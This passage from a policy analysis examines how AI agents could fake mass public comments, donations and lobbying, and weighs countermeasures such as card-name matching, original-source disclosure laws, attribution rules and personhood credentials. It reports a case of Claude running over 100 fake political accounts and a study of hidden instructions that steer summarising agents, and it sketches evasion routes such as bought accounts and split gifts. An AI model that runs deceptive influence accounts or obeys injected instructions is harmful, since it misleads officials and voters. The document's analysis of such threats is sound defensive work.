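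The 2026 bill has less support. The House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026) announced on 22 July that the committee had approved it. Legis1 reports that the vote was 24 to 19, with every voting Republican in favour and every Democrat against, even though the bill's sponsor, Representative Clay Higgins, said he had changed it to meet Democrats' concerns. The bill as introduced let agencies post one sample of a mass comment with a count of the rest. The chairman's substitute dropped that option, so the public could still see every letter.

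The full House does not appear to have voted on the bill since. The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first. Even if they did, agencies would have 18 months to update their websites.

### Checks by donation platforms

A donation platform can make checks that an air board cannot, because every donation comes with a payment. The usual address check compares the street number and ZIP code on the form with the card issuer's records. If a principal used 100 stolen names with cards registered at the principal's own address, most of the donations would fail this check. House Republicans investigating ActBlue reported in 2024 that it had begun rejecting gift cards automatically, which removes another easy way to donate under false names.

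But the address check generally ignores names. A stricter platform could require the name on the payment account to match the donor's. This would catch most invented and stolen names, unless the principal also controlled a payment account in each name. Such accounts are for sale. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* surveys websites that claim to sell accounts that have already passed identity checks, and concludes that fraudsters can "simply buy their way past a platform's defenses".

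Matching donors' names to the names on their cards does nothing about recruited donors, who pay with their own cards and get the money back elsewhere without the platform's knowledge. It would also inconvenience some honest people, such as a woman whose card is still in her maiden name. But it is probably the most worthwhile of all these checks, because the inconvenience would be small and invented donors are the easiest kind for an agent to produce. The FEC could require it of every committee that takes online gifts, because dishonest donors can now look for a campaign that doesn't check.

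### Tracing money to its original source

Some states require groups to report where their money originated, not just who handed it over. Arizona voters adopted the best-known of these laws, the Voters' Right to Know Act, in 2022. A group that spends more than $50,000 on advertising in a statewide campaign must disclose the original source of every contribution over $5,000, along with each intermediary. The original source is whoever earned the money through wages, investments or business. Large donors must tell the group whose money they are passing on. Alaska voters approved a similar rule for candidate elections in 2020.

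Under a law like Arizona's, the nonprofits in *Lewicki* could not have hidden the source of their money by naming one another. Each would have had to trace the money back to whoever earned it and report that source. An investigator would not have to prove control or a secret instruction, because the duty to report would apply regardless. However many shell companies an agent registered, they could not disguise the source if they had no income of their own.

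Tracing gifts to their original source would still not identify the one owner behind the hundred real companies that agents might run, because each company would have earned the money it gave. Small gifts are also exempt, so a principal could divide $350,000 among 70 names at $5,000 each. Arizona prohibits structuring gifts to evade the law, but enforcing that ban would require somebody to notice that the 70 donors were connected.

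These laws burden people who give to a nonprofit for its general work and don't want an advertisement to list them as backers. Arizona lets donors opt out of having their money used for campaign advertising, which removes much of the objection. Opponents have still challenged both states' laws in court on free speech grounds. Neither law covers federal elections. The DISCLOSE Act, a federal bill that would trace gifts of $10,000 or more through intermediaries, has repeatedly failed in Congress since 2010.

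### Attributing every agent's act to its principal

A legislature could also declare that an AI agent's acts count as its principal's. California's new law on public participation says that the word "person" does not include AI agents, but it does not specify whose act an agent's comment is. An early version would also have covered the Political Reform Act, the state's campaign finance and lobbying law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis. The final law leaves that act out, though according to GovBuddy's copy of the text, it should not be read to imply that AI systems are persons under other laws.

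*Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper about online platforms, offers a model for such a rule. It proposes that account holders should have the right to act through an agent, provided the agent does not replace them as the principal and gets no rights they lack. An election law based on the same principle would resolve the case of "Atlas-1", because the campaign's report would have to name the principal.

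The rule would have less effect on lobbying. It would confirm that the gas company's messages were its own, but the company would still not have to register if it had no human lobbyist. To require registration, Congress would have to add a test based on spending or the number of contacts.

The rule also would not help anyone find a hidden principal. It assigns responsibility once the facts are known, so it needs to be paired with a way to discover them. It would not cover the group that recommends a candidate to 1,000 people's agents either, because each agent's act would be attributed to its own user.

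The rule would be harshest on people whose agents malfunctioned or were hijacked, so it makes most sense in civil matters such as contribution limits, refunds and corrected reports, where mistakes are easy to correct. A prison sentence should still require proof that the user acted knowingly. A legislature could also encourage users to report hijacked agents promptly by excusing those who do.

### Limits set by AI companies

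Unlike campaigns and agencies, AI companies can see that one customer is paying for all 100 agents. Some also restrict political use. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited political campaigning and lobbying outright. Anthropic relaxed a similar ban the same year to allow more political work, but still prohibited deception and the targeting of voters.

These rules have not worked very well. In 2023 The Washington Post found that ChatGPT would write campaign messages aimed at particular groups of voters, although OpenAI's policy prohibited them. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a commercial operator had used Claude to run more than 100 fake political accounts for several clients, and that Claude decided when each account should comment on or like a post. Anthropic's monitoring eventually detected the operation and the company banned the accounts, but nobody outside the AI companies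 can tell how many operators they miss.

A narrow rule is probably easier to enforce than a broad one. A request to help with a letter about a tax bill looks much the same from a lobbyist as from a pensioner, so a ban on lobbying either goes unenforced or also stops the pensioner. A request to open 100 donor accounts under different names has few innocent explanations. Even a well-enforced rule would apply only to the company's own service, so a principal could avoid it by running an open-weight model.

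### Anonymity and exclusion

The most effective checks would also burden ordinary people the most. Oakland Privacy, quoted in the Assembly privacy committee's analysis, objected that Californians may speak at local meetings under an alias, and that officials would probably have to violate people's privacy to find out which comments were human. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could declare an inconvenient critic to be an AI and ignore them. After amendments protecting people's own use of AI, SB 1159 passed the Assembly 74–0 and the Senate 37–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). Officials still have no clear criteria for telling which commenters are human.

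A personhood credential answers the first objection better than an identity card would, since it proves that someone is a person without naming them. It should also fit more easily with the constitutional right to anonymous speech. But people have to trust the issuer. Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren't buying it* lists Spain, Germany, Brazil, Kenya and South Korea among the places that have banned World or taken regulatory action against it. Governments could issue the credentials instead, but a government's critics may not want to need its approval to be counted as people. Tech Policy Press' *A Landscape Survey of Private Digital Credentials* notes that companies benefit from this distrust of governments by presenting themselves as neutral utilities.

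Any credential also excludes people who cannot get one, such as someone without a passport or a smartphone. On a proposal like Idaho's work requirements for Medicaid, these may be the people with the most at stake. Lighter checks exclude fewer people. Planners quoted in Planning Magazine suggest asking commenters only for their ZIP code, or what stake they have in the issue. An agent with a leaked database could answer both, so such checks would mainly stop careless operators. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club sees "a race to the bottom", in which fake comments discredit real ones and safeguards then discourage real commenters.

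Agencies could avoid much of this by accepting every comment but counting only the verified ones. They have to consider a good argument whoever sends it, and they need proof of distinct people only when they report how many support or oppose a rule. People without credentials would still be missing from the count, but agencies would have to answer their arguments.

### Agents as representatives

Some hope instead that agents will let far more people take part. The Assembly analysis describes a British service called Objector, which scans planning applications and drafts objections. Its founders, a couple in Kent, built it after spending what they estimated was hundreds of hours opposing a single building conversion. Experts warn that it could overwhelm planning offices. But most people don't have hundreds of hours to spend, so without such tools the process favours those who can pay a lawyer.

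Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, takes the idea much further by proposing that every citizen have an agent that knows their views and votes for them on each proposed law. The citizen could step in at any time. Lavi argues that this would make direct democracy possible because software can read every bill, which people can't. Lavi also worries that the public or the agents could be manipulated, that votes might not stay private, and that politicians would have to build a system that takes away their own power. Lavi's only answer to the last worry is a version of Pascal's wager, that the system may never be adopted but certainly won't be if nobody develops it.

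Lavi's reply on privacy is the least convincing. Lavi argues that people care less about political anonymity than they used to, and may not need it once power is widely shared. But an employer or a violent neighbour can punish someone for a vote, just as a government can. The plan also depends on every citizen having exactly one agent, so it would need the same one-per-person check as a public comment system.

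Some evidence suggests that agents can represent people's views. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) trained language models on Brazilians' choices between policies from the 2022 presidential election. The models predicted people's other choices better than simply assuming that everyone supports all the proposals of the candidate on their side.

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested how people feel about being represented. In a preregistered experiment, 746 Americans each tried three ways of dividing a budget among AI safety priorities. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they joined a discussion with four AI agents themselves, 6.9 when an agent interviewed them and then spoke for them in the discussion, and 6.1 when a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone.

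Agents closed 68 per cent of the gap between the single AI and direct participation on a longer satisfaction questionnaire and 82 per cent on a measure of fairness, but only a little over half on the simple ten-point scale. People who participated directly did so with AI agents playing invented characters. When asked to compare having an agent with a discussion among humans, which none of them had tried in the study, people split about evenly.

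The same researchers ran 5,947 discussions among simulated people to see what gives an agent influence. Agents instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative moved the final budget closer to their person's wishes. Agents that spoke later also had more influence, as did those built on Claude Opus 5, while those built on Mistral Large had less. Four-fifths of the human participants were moderately or extremely worried that people could manipulate such a system.

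One agent per person would not give everyone equal influence. A principal limited to one agent might still pay for a better model and tell it to be stubborn. Limiting how often each agent may speak, as Anthis and colleagues suggest, would help with message length but not with model quality.

A principal could also try to take control of other people's agents. Gudiño-Rosero studied attacks in which one participant hides instructions in their text, telling the AI that summarises the group's views to amplify some opinions or suppress others. Models that reason before answering can better resist these attacks. But if such an attack worked on a million citizens' agents, each agent would still have a valid credential and a different human owner, so the principal would not need any false identities.
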